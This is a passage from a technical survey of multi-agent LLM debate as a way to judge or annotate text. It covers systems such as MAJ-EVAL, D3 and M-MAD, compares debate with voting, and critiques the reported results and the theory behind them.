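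1. The researcher supplies documents about the task, such as interview studies with parents or doctors.
2. A model lists the groups of people in the documents, what each group cares about and the evidence for it. For children's reading, one entry says that parents want questions to stimulate creativity and curiosity rather than factual recall.
3. The model merges similar groups and writes a persona for each distinct concern within a group. A persona contains demographic details, the concern itself, an area of expertise, psychological traits and social relationships.
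4. Each agent evaluates the text alone.
5. The agents in each group debate among themselves and may revise their evaluations. A moderator, also a model, chooses the next speaker and gives priority to unresolved disagreements and neglected points of view.
6. An aggregator averages the groups' final ratings and combines their comments.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on two sets of texts that experts had rated. The first is 70 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote for use in reading stories with children aged three to six. The experts rated the pairs' grammar, relevance, connection to the story and educational suitability. The second is 102 summaries of medical research, 17 from each of six models. Its ratings cover fluency, the direction of the treatment's effect, the strength of the evidence, and whether the summary has the right patients, treatment and outcome.

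MAJ-EVAL ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on Qwen3-235B. The baselines were ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which measure similarity to a reference text, and G-Eval and ChatEval, which ran on GPT-4 and those two models. MAJ-EVAL correlated better with the experts than any baseline on most dimensions, especially specialised ones such as educational suitability and the direction of a treatment's effect. It did less well on grammar, perhaps because personas written around educational concerns give grammar little weight. It also correlated less well than BERTScore and G-Eval on the patients, treatment and outcome in the medical summaries. ChatEval improved on G-Eval for the children's questions but not for the medical summaries.

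Chen and colleagues report the absolute values of their correlations, so a judge that ranked the texts in exactly the reverse of the experts' order, with a Spearman coefficient of −1, would receive a perfect score. Absolute values make sense for comparing a measure of quality with a measure of errors, but here they could hide a group that consistently disagreed with the experts.

The MAJ-EVAL experiments, unlike ChatEval's, also compared the agents' ratings before and after the debate. Many groups' ratings already matched the experts' well before the debate. Afterward, the correlation rose for 15 of the 20 groups, and the average correlation rose on both tasks. The groups rated the same texts, so their results are not independent, but the direction is fairly consistent. In a separate test, agents with full personas also did better than agents with one-line descriptions such as "You are a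 preschool teacher who often reads books to your students."

The correlation fell for a few groups, including the language researchers who judged the children's questions. Their first ratings followed the task description closely, but during the debate they began to consider vocabulary richness and how well a question helps a child draw inferences, neither of which the human experts had rated. Chen and colleagues regard such additions as a benefit, and they may be useful to a person who reads the comments, but they are a source of error when the goal is to simulate those experts' scores.

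The test also gives little evidence of whether MAJ-EVAL's parent agents rate texts as real parents do. The reference ratings come from experts, so a parent agent scores well only by agreeing with experts. Chen and colleagues ask for datasets with ratings from several kinds of people, which would allow a direct test of how closely each agent matches the people it represents.

### D3: advocates, a judge and a jury

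In ChatEval and MAJ-EVAL, the agents that argue also decide. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) separates the two jobs, as a court does. In its adversarial debate, advocates each argue for one answer, a judge scores their arguments, and a panel of jurors votes on the verdict without talking to each other.

The one of its two protocols that uses less compute has a single round. Three advocates for each answer write their defences in parallel, and a model merges each set of three into one. The judge scores both merged defences from 1 to 20 on criteria such as relevance, accuracy and strength of reasoning. Five jurors then read the question, the answers, the anonymised arguments and the judge's scores, and decide by majority vote, with the judge's scores breaking any tie. The jurors' personas are a retired ethics professor, an environmental activist, a business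 owner, a social worker and a technology entrepreneur.

In the longer protocol, each answer has one advocate, who revises the defence after reading the opponent's last argument and the judge's feedback. A stopping rule ends the debate when the gap between the two scores stabilises or the debate exceeds its token or round limit. Of 1,200 debates, 58% ended by the second round. The debates averaged 2.71 of a possible five rounds and used 40% fewer tokens than five full rounds would have. Forcing the debates to continue changed only 6% of the verdicts, mostly in near-ties.

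Harrasse and colleagues tested D3 on MT-Bench, on 683 questions from AlignBench and on 3,436 comparisons from AUTO-J. They used GPT-4-Turbo for every role in D3 and in the reimplemented baselines. On MT-Bench, a single judge agreed with the human preferences 72.5% of the time, ChatEval 78.2%, D3's short protocol 85.1% and its long protocol 86.3%. Kappa was 0.45 for the single judge and 0.60 for the long protocol. The gains on the other two datasets were similar, but the paper also describes AUTO-J as using GPT-4's judgements, so agreement on that dataset may partly be with GPT-4 rather than with people.

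These gains are much larger than ChatEval's, but debate may account for little of them. Harrasse and colleagues broke down the short protocol's result on MT-Bench as follows.

| Jury | Accuracy | Same verdict after swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% |

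Moving from one juror to five adds 8.8 points and the personas add another 3.8, which together make up the whole 12.6-point gain over the single judge. The juror without a persona has exactly the same accuracy and kappa as the single judge. Either that juror read the debate and the arguments did not help, or the row is the single judge under another name and the breakdown never isolates the debate's effect. Measuring that effect would require five jurors who vote without reading the advocates' arguments, and the paper has no such test.

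The choice of personas seems to matter less than having personas at all. In ten experiments, each with five personas drawn at random from a pool of 50, accuracy averaged 85.9%, compared with 86.1% for the chosen five and 82.7% for jurors without personas. Personas helped far more on subjective tasks such as writing and ethics (80.9% against 75.2%) than on coding, mathematics and facts (80.6% against 80.1%). However, two categories at about 81% cannot average to the 85.1% reported for the whole benchmark, so the category figures are best read as a rough pattern.

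The advantage also depends on the model. With the open model Llama 3 70B in every role, the short protocol scored 73.9% on 100 questions and ChatEval scored 73.1%. That difference is less than one question. A single Llama judge scored 68.3%.

Harrasse and colleagues add a mathematical argument for debating in rounds. They model the gap between the two answers' scores after r rounds as a random quantity with the distribution

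δᵣ ~ Beta(α₀ + wᵣ, β₀ + r − wᵣ)

where wᵣ counts the rounds in which the gap grew, and α₀ and β₀ describe the expectation before the debate. As r grows, the variance shrinks towards zero, so the gap settles. Their theorem says that it settles at the true difference in quality, but the proof assumes that its expected value already approaches that difference. A debate could therefore satisfy the rest of the model while settling on the wrong winner. The judge's instructions also ask for feedback that will produce "more divergent scores in future rounds", so a widening gap may partly reflect the prompt.

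Contrary to another theorem, using several advocates per answer does not always widen the expected gap between a better answer and a worse one, even when only the best defence of each counts. Suppose every defence of the better answer scores 18, while a defence of the worse answer is equally likely to score 10 or 18. With one advocate each, the average gap is 4. With three each, the worse answer gets at least one defence worth 18 seven times out of eight, and the average gap falls to 1. More advocates can help a weak answer when its defences vary in quality and the strong answer has little room to improve.

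D3 reportedly uses 3,050 tokens per comparison with its short protocol and 4,650 with its long one, compared with 850 for a single judge and 2,800 for ChatEval. The 3,050 figure seems low, because five jurors who each read the question, both answers and the arguments should by themselves use at least as many tokens as five single judges, or 4,250.

### M-MAD: one kind of error at a time

ChatEval's agents discuss the overall quality of a text, which can make it hard to settle any particular point. Feng, Su and colleagues (2024), in *M-MAD*, apply debate to machine translation, where human annotators already follow a detailed scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They mark each error in a translation, assign it a category and call it major or minor. In the version that Feng and colleagues use, the score is

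score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

so a translation without errors scores 0. M-MAD has three stages.

1. Four agents annotate the translation separately, one each for accuracy, fluency, style and terminology. Each has four worked examples in its prompt.
2. If an agent finds an error, two debaters discuss that agent's annotations. The first starts from the original annotations, and the second from a copy in which every major error has become minor. Each reads the other's version and may change its own. After every round, another model checks whether they agree. If they still disagree when the rounds run out, the original annotations stand.
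3. A final judge combines the four lists and removes duplicates, and the formula turns the remaining errors into a score.

A Chinese review of a watch ends by saying that the watch is nice to wear and makes an impressive gift, but the machine translation leaves this ending out. In the first stage, M-MAD's agents found three major errors, two of them for the missing ending, and three minor ones, which would have given a score of −18. The debate changed all the major errors to minor, raising the score to −6. The final judge then removed two overlapping annotations, raising it to −4, the same as the human score.

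The two scores agree but are based on different errors. The human annotation lists four awkward words but not the missing ending, while M-MAD lists two omissions, a mistranslation and one awkward phrase. Leaving out a whole clause is arguably a major error, so the first stage may have judged it more accurately. If so, the debate brought the score closer to the human one but made the judgement less accurate. Across the Chinese–English data, M-MAD found 78% of the errors that people had marked, and 41% of the errors it marked matched a human one.

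The experiments used human MQM scores from a 2023 competition for translation metrics, with 68,130 translated segments in three language pairs. M-MAD and the competing model judges ran on GPT-4o mini. Each method's overall score is the average of four measures, two of how well it ranks and scores whole translation systems and two of how well it does the same for individual segments. M-MAD averaged 0.814 over Chinese–English and English–German, compared with 0.784 and 0.772 for the single-judge methods GEMBA-MQM and EAPrompt, and 0.826 for XCOMET-Ensemble, the best metric trained on human ratings. On Hebrew–English, M-MAD came fifth, at 0.787 against 0.807 for the leader, although Feng and colleagues describe it as superior to all other metrics.

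Most of M-MAD's advantage comes from dividing the task. The full system scored 0.808 on Chinese–English. Removing the division into four dimensions lowered the score by 0.041, while removing the final judge lowered it by 0.011 and removing the debate by only 0.006. Even the debate's small contribution may not come from the arguments. The debaters are told to lean towards "minor" when the severity is hard to decide, and one of them begins with only minor errors. Since the first stage tends to be too severe, a single agent with the same instruction might improve the score by as much.

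Badly organised debate lowered the result by much more than this debate raised it. The 0.808 came from debating only the severity of errors. When the agents debated the categories instead, the result fell to 0.666, and with no set topic it was 0.737. Feng and colleagues also applied three existing debate methods to GEMBA-MQM's annotations without dividing them by dimension, which lowered the result from 0.784 to between 0.665 and 0.728. They suspect that the agents could not find a clear point to argue about.

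How a debate ended mattered less. Stopping at consensus scored 0.808, and letting a judge decide after a fixed number of rounds scored 0.805, compared with 0.802 without debate. Two versions with a reviewer who questioned the debaters scored 0.798 and 0.790, both worse than no debate. In a test of up to five rounds, the ranking of whole systems was best after three, and the scoring of individual segments stopped improving at about the same point.

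### The main design choices

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of debate systems, reports that a single judge makes the final decision in 38.4% of them and an editor composes the final response in 3.3%. For annotation, a single judge is convenient when the discussion produces a list of errors, as in M-MAD, because duplicates must be merged. A vote or an average keeps more of the panel's disagreement, which a researcher may want to record alongside the label.

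Agents' room to conform depends on what they see before committing to a judgement. MAJ-EVAL's agents form a first opinion alone, whereas in ChatEval's default order only the first speaker does. D3's jurors never see each other's votes, but they see the judge's scores, which could pull all five in the same direction.

None of the four systems lets its agents look anything up. Another survey, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), describes newer judges that gather evidence and run checks before giving a verdict. If every member of a panel lacks the same fact, such a check is likely to help more than another round of discussion.

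| | ChatEval | MAJ-EVAL | D3 | M-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Referees with general personas | Groups with personas from documents | Advocates, judge, jurors | Four annotators, pairs of debaters, final judge |
| What agents see of others' judgements | Earlier statements | Nothing at first, then their own group's statements | Jurors see the judge's scores but not each other's votes | Each debater sees the other's annotations |
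| Order | One by one, or simultaneous | Moderator picks the next speaker | Advocates in parallel, then jurors | Both debaters respond in each round |
| Rounds | 2 by default | Not fixed | 1, or up to 5 | Best results with 3 |
| Stopping | After the last round | Open-ended, under the moderator | Stable scores or spent budget | Agreement or round limit |
| Aggregation | Majority vote or average | Average of the groups | Jury majority, judge breaks ties | Judge merges errors, formula gives the score |

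## Whether debate brings a panel closer to human judgements than one judge or a vote

A panel debate is worth the extra computation only if it brings the result closer to human labels than a vote without discussion does. ChatEval's small gains don't show this, because they were measured against a single agent. Two theoretical papers reach opposite conclusions. Most experiments have found little or no benefit from discussion, with some exceptions among stronger models.

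### Two mathematical models of debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, represent a judge's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible label. On average, the judge picks label k with probability

pₖ = αₖ / Σⱼ αⱼ

where αₖ is the weight on that label. A judge with a weight of 3 on the right label and 2 on the wrong one is right 60% of the time. After each round, every judge adds one unit of weight to a label for each panel member who chose it, counting its own choice too.

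Suppose three judges all start with weights of 3 and 2 and answer independently. The table follows them through one round of discussion.

| Right answers in the first round | Probability | New weights | Chance that each judge is right next time | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6 and 2 | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5 and 3 | 62.5% | 68.4% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 and 4 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
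| 0 | 6.4% | 3 and 5 | 37.5% | 31.6% |
| Weighted average | | | 60.0% | 64.2% |

After the discussion, each judge is still right 60% of the time on average. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model, where a judge's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value in the next round equals its current value. A vote after the discussion is slightly less accurate than a vote on the first answers, which would have been right 64.8% of the time. This is because the chance outcome of the first round now affects all the judges, so their errors are no longer independent.

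The proof assumes that each judge's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the judges whose labels it receives. This is true if all the judges are copies of one model and each receives labels from all the others. The proof also assumes that judges count one another's labels without weighing the reasons given for them, so debate can add little beyond the exchange of labels.

If judges answer independently and are most likely to choose the right label, the chance that their vote is right approaches 100% as the panel grows. If they are more likely to choose the wrong label, a vote is less accurate than a single judge. For example, three independent judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

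The model in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) centres on the judges' reasons. Each judge has beliefs about how to interpret the item and treats the other judges' responses as evidence about which interpretation is right.

- A judge's response depends only on the interpretation it adopts and on its own parameters.
- The right interpretation leads to the right answer more often than any other does.
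- The item itself is more probable under the right interpretation.
- No judge rules out any interpretation at the start.
- Once the interpretation is fixed, the judges' responses are independent.
- At least one response in the first round is more probable under the right interpretation than under any other.

From these assumptions, Hu and colleagues derive a theorem that the vote after a debate is right more often than the vote before it.

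The two models differ on whether a good reason can outweigh a larger number of bad ones. Suppose a judge gives the right interpretation a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and then reads three responses. One supports the right label with a reason that is nine times as probable under the right interpretation as under the wrong one. The other two support the wrong label with vague reasons, each 0.8 times as probable under the right interpretation as under the wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are 1.5 × 9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 8.64, so the judge's confidence rises to 90%. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the same three labels count as one vote against two, and a judge who starts with weights of 3 for the right label and 2 for the wrong one drops from 60% to 50%. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) calls the two models complementary, since each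 holds under its own assumptions.

However, the theorem of Hu and colleagues does not follow from their assumptions, because one good response is not enough to make a round of debate helpful. Suppose a judge is 60% confident in the right interpretation, which is odds of 1.5, and then sees one good response and two bad ones. If the good response is only twice as probable under the right interpretation, and each bad one is twice as probable under the wrong interpretation, the odds become 1.5 × 2 × ½ × ½ = 0.75, and the judge's confidence falls to 43%. The proof shows that a round with the good response is better than the same round without it, but not that the round improves on the judge's earlier belief.

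The proof also treats the accuracy of the first vote as roughly equal to the average accuracy of the individual judges, which leaves out the benefit of voting. Seven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 71% of the time, and at 70% each they reach 87%. If a debate leaves the seven judges unanimous, it has to raise their individual accuracy from 60% to more than 71% to beat the vote.

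Whether debate helps therefore depends on how well language models recognise good reasons, which cannot be worked out from either model. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a "private critique" to the model of Choi and colleagues to represent this ability. After reading the debate, a judge adds weight according to its own assessment of the arguments. If this weight favours the right answer more than the judge's existing belief does, accuracy tends to rise from round to round. If it favours the right answer only as much as the existing belief does, the martingale remains.

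### Experiments with a vote as the baseline

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, with debates of two, three and five rounds. Six of the benchmarks cover subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and logic, and each of their questions has a correct answer. The seventh, HH-RLHF, consists of pairs of chatbot responses labelled with human preferences, and the experiment used 300 of these pairs. The table shows the results when every copy saw all the others' responses.

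| | Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | Qwen2.5-7B, human preferences | Llama 3.1 8B, all seven | Llama 3.1 8B, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.1% | 47.7% | 62.0% | 44.4% |
| Vote of five | 76.9% | 48.7% | 72.4% | 49.7% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 49.7% | 69.3% | 52.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 50.7% | 67.6% | 52.7% |

For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads by about 2.5 points when the arithmetic questions are excluded. The average accuracy of the individual judges hardly changed between rounds, as the martingale model predicts.

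On the human preferences, debate scored slightly higher than the vote with both models, but the scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models barely detected what people preferred, so no way of combining their verdicts could have revealed much. The study is therefore weak evidence about human judgement, though it is good evidence about questions with right answers.

Choi and colleagues also changed the debate to favour right answers. When they stopped any judge that got a question right from changing its answer, Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6%. This requires knowing the answers, but it shows that the right answer often appears in the panel and is then lost or outvoted. A practical version lets a judge keep its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. This raised the two-round debate's score to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote.

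Hu and colleagues found more support for debate. They had seven copies of a model debate for up to ten rounds on six sets of judging tasks, such as deciding which of two answers follows an instruction better. Across 22 combinations of model and task set, debate scored higher than the vote in 15, lower in six and the same in one. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model on most of the tasks, debate beat the vote on all six sets and raised accuracy on the instruction-following set from 77.8% to 81.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, debate lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 74.0% on judging whether statements about sports are plausible. Stronger models may benefit more because they are better at telling good reasons from bad ones, but many of the differences are within the margins of error.

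The comparison is also uneven because the vote used seven calls per item, whereas a debate that ran for all ten rounds used 77 calls with longer prompts. A vote with the same amount of compute might have closed some of the gap.

To save some of this computation, Hu and colleagues propose a rule for stopping the debate once the judgements stabilise. The rule applies to a whole set of items at once.

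1. After each round, count how many of the seven judges are right on each item.
2. Fit a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions to these counts. The mixture can have one peak for items that nearly all the judges get right and another for items that nearly all get wrong.
3. Measure the largest gap between this round's cumulative distribution and the previous round's, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
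4. Stop when the gap has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

The rule stopped the debates after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with running all ten. A fixed limit of three rounds did almost as well. With Gemini, the rule stopped the debates after four to eight rounds, and accuracy was 0.03 to 0.61 points higher than with three. Applying the rule also requires knowing which judges are right, so on unlabelled data a researcher would have to choose the number of rounds using a labelled sample.

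On JudgeBench, one of the six sets, most panels had become unanimous by the second round, either all right or all wrong.

### A strict and a lenient judge

Most of the tasks so far have a right answer. Scoring an essay relies more on the rater's judgement, and Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Consensus* that debate moved model scores on such tasks away from human ones. They used 600 Korean essays, scored by two trained raters for content, organisation and expression, and 700 English summaries of news articles, scored by three raters for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They compared the model scores with the average human score on a five-point scale. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5.

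In the debate, one model played both a strict and a lenient judge. For essays, the strict judge had instructions to assume that the text had flaws and to give high scores only on clear evidence to the contrary. The lenient judge had instructions to recognise the essay's potential and to give at least 3 unless there was an obvious flaw. Both judges first scored the text independently. Over four more rounds, each read the other's latest scores and reasons and could revise its own. The final score was the average of the two.

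Song and colleagues then changed one part of the design at a time.

- The strict judge scored the texts alone, which tests the effect of the role without any discussion.
- Two judges with the same neutral prompt debated, which tests the discussion without the roles.
- The strict and lenient judges debated without seeing each other's scores, only the reasons, with every number removed. This tests for anchoring, a pull towards whatever number one has just seen.

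They also ran the lenient judge alone. The table shows the root mean square error and Spearman correlation, averaged over the six models.

| | Essays: error | Essays: correlation | Essays: mean score | Summaries: error | Summaries: correlation | Summaries: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | | | 3.49 | | | 4.29 |
| Single neutral judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.35 | 0.682 | 0.458 | 3.94 |
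| Strict and lenient debate | 0.935 | 0.424 | 2.90 | 0.813 | 0.409 | 3.83 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 2.73 | 0.884 | 0.447 | 3.67 |
| Neutral debate | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.25 | 0.687 | 0.447 | 3.96 |
| Debate with hidden scores | 1.040 | 0.399 | 2.77 | 0.994 | 0.368 | 3.67 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.478 | 3.57 | 0.498 | 0.417 | 4.23 |

On essays, the strict judge alone had a much larger error than the neutral judge but almost the same correlation. It ranked the essays nearly as well but scored them about three quarters of a point too low. A researcher with a small sample of human scores could correct much of the error by adding a constant. The debate between the strict and lenient judges also lowered the correlation, which adding a constant cannot change.

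Neutral roles brought the error most of the way back to the single judge's level. On summaries, they also restored most of the lost correlation. On essays, debate with opposed roles had lowered the correlation by 0.080, and neutral roles recovered only 0.027. Song and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the roles rather than the discussion. The error results fit that explanation, but on essays the discussion seems to have lowered the correlation even without opposed roles.

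The discussion also increased the strict judge's influence. When the strict and lenient judges worked alone, their mean scores averaged 3.15 for essays and 3.95 for summaries. After they debated, the averages fell to 2.90 and 3.83. The prompts may partly explain this. For essays, the strict judge "may raise" a score that was too harsh, while the lenient judge has to lower any high score it gave without evidence. The instructions for summaries are more even, and the drop there was about half as large.

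Song and colleagues describe the lenient prompt's effect as only about a tenth of the strict prompt's, but they measure both effects from the human average. Measured from the neutral judge, the lenient prompt raised essay scores by 0.23 and the strict one lowered them by 0.61. On summaries, the two effects were about equal, at 0.29 and 0.26. The lenient judge's low error may also be due in large part to people scoring these texts generously, since its correlations were lower than the neutral judge's.

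Hiding the scores made the results worse, so anchoring was probably not the main problem. The two judges ended further apart, with an average gap on essays of 0.39 points instead of 0.18. Song and colleagues conclude that seeing the scores helps the judges coordinate. But coordination alone did not bring their scores closer to human ones. On essays, the strict and lenient judges for each of the two Qwen models agreed almost completely after one exchange, on scores far below the human ones.

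The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-4o-mini's error on essays rose from 0.518 to 1.207 when it debated with roles, and its correlation fell from 0.516 to 0.315. Gemma 3 27B's error hardly changed (0.528 and 0.526). On both tasks, the larger Qwen model had lower error and higher correlation in a neutral debate than alone. These exceptions make it hard to say that discussion itself is harmful.

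Song and colleagues tested only one pair of roles, one way of averaging and a fixed number of rounds, and their protocol does not replicate any earlier system. Their models are small by late-2026 standards, and those with public sizes have at most 27 billion parameters. The single judge was prompted to be a "strict and consistent evaluator" for summaries but not for essays. This may have lowered its summary scores and made debate look better there than it would have against a neutral prompt.

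### Biases that grow during a debate

Several judges might do better than one because they could correct one another's biases. *Judging with Many Minds* tested this with the pair of roles it took from ChatEval, in which a critic challenges the first judge's verdict. For each of four biases, the researchers changed the prompt in a way that should not affect which answer is better and counted how often the verdict stayed the same.

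- **Position:** they swapped the order of the two answers.
- **Verbosity:** they made one answer longer without improving it.
- **Bandwagon:** they added a statement that most people preferred one of the answers.
- **Chain of thought:** they asked the judges to work through the question themselves before comparing the answers.

The experiment covered nine pairings of judge and critic on 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 from a second dataset. Consistency fell after the first round of debate in all nine pairings, for all four biases and on both datasets. On MT-Bench, the average fall was about 10 percentage points for chain of thought, 9 for position, 8 for verbosity and 4 for the bandwagon statement. Stronger models also became less consistent; when DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, its consistency after a swap fell from 82% to 72%. Consistency did not change significantly in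 later rounds.

Debate resisted the bandwagon statement best. With Llama 3.3 70B as the critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency rose slightly, from 74.6% to 76.0%. This may be because a critic that looks for grounds to disagree also offers some protection against an appeal to what most people think.

Consistency could have fallen without each bias growing, because a debate that makes a judge's verdicts less repeatable in general will lower consistency whatever the researchers change in the prompt. Running the same debate twice with an unchanged prompt would help separate the two explanations by showing how often the verdict changes anyway. Consistency fell by similar amounts for quite different biases, which suggests that instability accounts for part of the result, and the prompt that encourages the critic to disagree could easily cause that instability. Either way, a verdict that depends on the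 order of the answers is a poor substitute for a human label.

The same study found less trouble when the judges did not talk to each other. Several models judged each pair separately, and a "meta-judge" then read their verdicts and either picked one or wrote its own. The meta-judge's consistency was usually within about two points of a single judge's. On the second dataset, GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict after a swap in 85% of cases when it acted as meta-judge over four models' verdicts, compared with 79% when it judged alone.

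### Better roles and mixed models

These panels may have been badly composed. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and pairing a strict judge with a lenient one is a crude way to vary a panel. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) lists different models, prompts and roles as ways to produce more varied arguments and reduce blind spots. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) makes a theoretical argument, similar to Hu and colleagues' model, that debate can strengthen the right view when responses are diverse but can entrench a shared misconception when they are correlated.

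Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested a panel of three strong models from different companies (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on a highly subjective task. Five people had rated 200 short Persian literary texts, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5, for six qualities on a three-point scale. The models scored the texts separately, then commented on one another's scores and could revise their own where they disagreed. The table gives Spearman correlations with the average human rating. The single judge with examples is GPT-4.1, which did best of the models given human-rated examples.

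| | Originality | Fluency | Elaboration | Emotion | Creativity | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge with examples | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Vote of the three models | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Debate of the three models | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

Debate came closer to human judgements than the vote did on five of the six qualities, but the average difference was only 0.03, too small to mean much with 200 texts. Modarres and colleagues see no clear improvement. For attractiveness, none of the three correlations was significantly different from zero. Debate can add little if no member of the panel can predict what people find attractive.

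The wording of the questions mattered more than the debate. When the researchers paraphrased the question about fluency, Claude's scores correlated at only 0.33 with its earlier scores. The number of different content words in a text correlated at 0.67 with the human ratings of elaboration, well above any of the methods in the table. That figure covers all 200 texts, whereas the table averages the correlations for human and machine texts, so the two are not strictly comparable.

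*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debates among different small models with votes by matching teams. Debate trailed the vote by about one percentage point in its main teams of three and by about two in pairs. When the vote gave more weight to models that were more accurate on their own, its lead grew to 1.35 points in teams of three and 3.40 in pairs. Debate beat the vote only in teams made up entirely of strong models, by 0.44 points. Mixing models of unequal ability seems a poor way to add diversity to a debate, because a weak model can persuade a strong one, whereas a weighted vote can give the weak model little weight.

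Song and colleagues also split their strict and lenient roles between two models, and none of the four combinations they tried beat the best single judge. The choice of model for each role made a large difference. The error on essays was 1.143 with the smaller Qwen model as the strict judge and Gemma 3 27B as the lenient one, and 0.746 with the roles reversed. Gemma alone had an error of 0.528.

Roles that fit the subject may help debate a little. Choi and colleagues gave their agents personas chosen for the task, such as a doctor and a psychologist for medical questions. Debate scored 84.2% after two rounds and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. But on school mathematics, with personas such as a mathematician and an economist, debate scored 80.3% and the vote 93.7%. When Hu and colleagues had Gemini judges argue for opposite sides on five of their task sets, debate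 did worse than the vote on all five and worse than a single judge on four.

The clearest success came from a critic without position bias. *Judging with Many Minds* used an older Qwen model, altered so that the order of the answers could not affect its verdict. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped in 79% of cases when it judged alone, and in 67% after one round of debate with a copy of itself as critic. With the altered critic, the figure was 82% after one round and 83% after three. Judges can therefore benefit from a debate if another member reliably lacks their bias. But position bias is unusually easy to remove, and asking a single judge in both orders detects it with less computation. There is no equally simple way to correct a model whose taste differs from the annotators'.

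The judges could also be trained to debate. *Learning from Self-Debate* argues that training can align a model's private critique with the right answers, so that its accuracy rises over the rounds. For annotation, this would mean training on human labels. A project with enough labels for that could also use them to train a single judge or to weight a vote, so a trained panel would have to beat those alternatives as well.

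## Debate as a simulation of annotators settling their disagreements

Annotators who work together often discuss only the items they first labeled differently. If models discussed these items in the same way, they might reach the label the annotators would have agreed on. A good simulation has to settle disputes as particular annotators would, which takes more than improving the average label.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), a study of how well models detect made-up statements, two people separately relabelled samples on which the published label and two models did not all agree. Together, they then reviewed all five labels for each sample: their own two, the published one and the two models' predictions. If one person adopted the other's view, it became the final label. If neither gave way, a majority vote over the five labels decided. A program can follow almost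 the same steps with models in place of the two people, but it may reach different labels.

### Three models discuss specialist texts

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, simulated this kind of discussion between annotators in finance, law and biomedicine. They took 200 items from each of five datasets that experts had labelled by consensus. The simulated discussion has four steps.

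1. Three models receive the task, the guidelines and the item. Each reasons step by step and chooses a label.
2. If all three labels are the same, that label is final and there is no discussion.
3. Otherwise, a program collects the labels and reasons into a discussion history. Each model reads it alongside the original item and labels the item again.
4. The discussion ends when the models agree or after two rounds. If they still disagree, a majority vote decides.

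If the models agree on an item at once, it takes three calls instead of nine. The table shows how often two of the models, each working alone, matched the experts. GPT-4o answered directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length before answering.

| Dataset | What the annotator decides | Labels | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFinD | How two people, companies or other entities in a financial text are related | 22 | 67.5% | 73.0% |
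| FOMC | Whether a sentence favours looser or tighter monetary policy | 3 | 68.5% | 74.0% |
| CUAD | What type of clause a passage in a contract is | 32 | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| FoDS | What function a section of a court decision has | 7 | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| CODA-19 | What role a segment of a research abstract has | 5 | 74.0% | 84.5% |

Tseng and colleagues tried three panels of models, which included two, one and no reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Labels reached through discussion matched the expert labels more often than those chosen by a vote on the same models' first answers. Accuracy rose over the rounds, and fewer than ten items were still in dispute at the end.

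Debate did better here than in most comparisons with a vote. The panels combined different models, mostly from different companies, so their members probably shared fewer mistakes than copies of one model would. However, the baseline was somewhat weak because the vote used answers from step-by-step prompting. In tests by Tseng and colleagues, this prompting had lowered the average accuracy of all four non-reasoning models by 0.4 to 1.7 points compared with direct answers. A vote on direct answers might have narrowed the gap.

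All the panels also scored below the upper limit that Tseng and colleagues estimated for them. They calculated this limit by counting the items for which at least one model had the expert label at the start, on the assumption that a discussion rarely produces a right label that no model has proposed. On some items, therefore, at least one model started with the expert label but the panel ended with a different one.

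The models' behaviour in the discussions helps explain the loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its first label, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, including some that were correct. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning model may be overconfident, or its arguments persuasive even when they are wrong.

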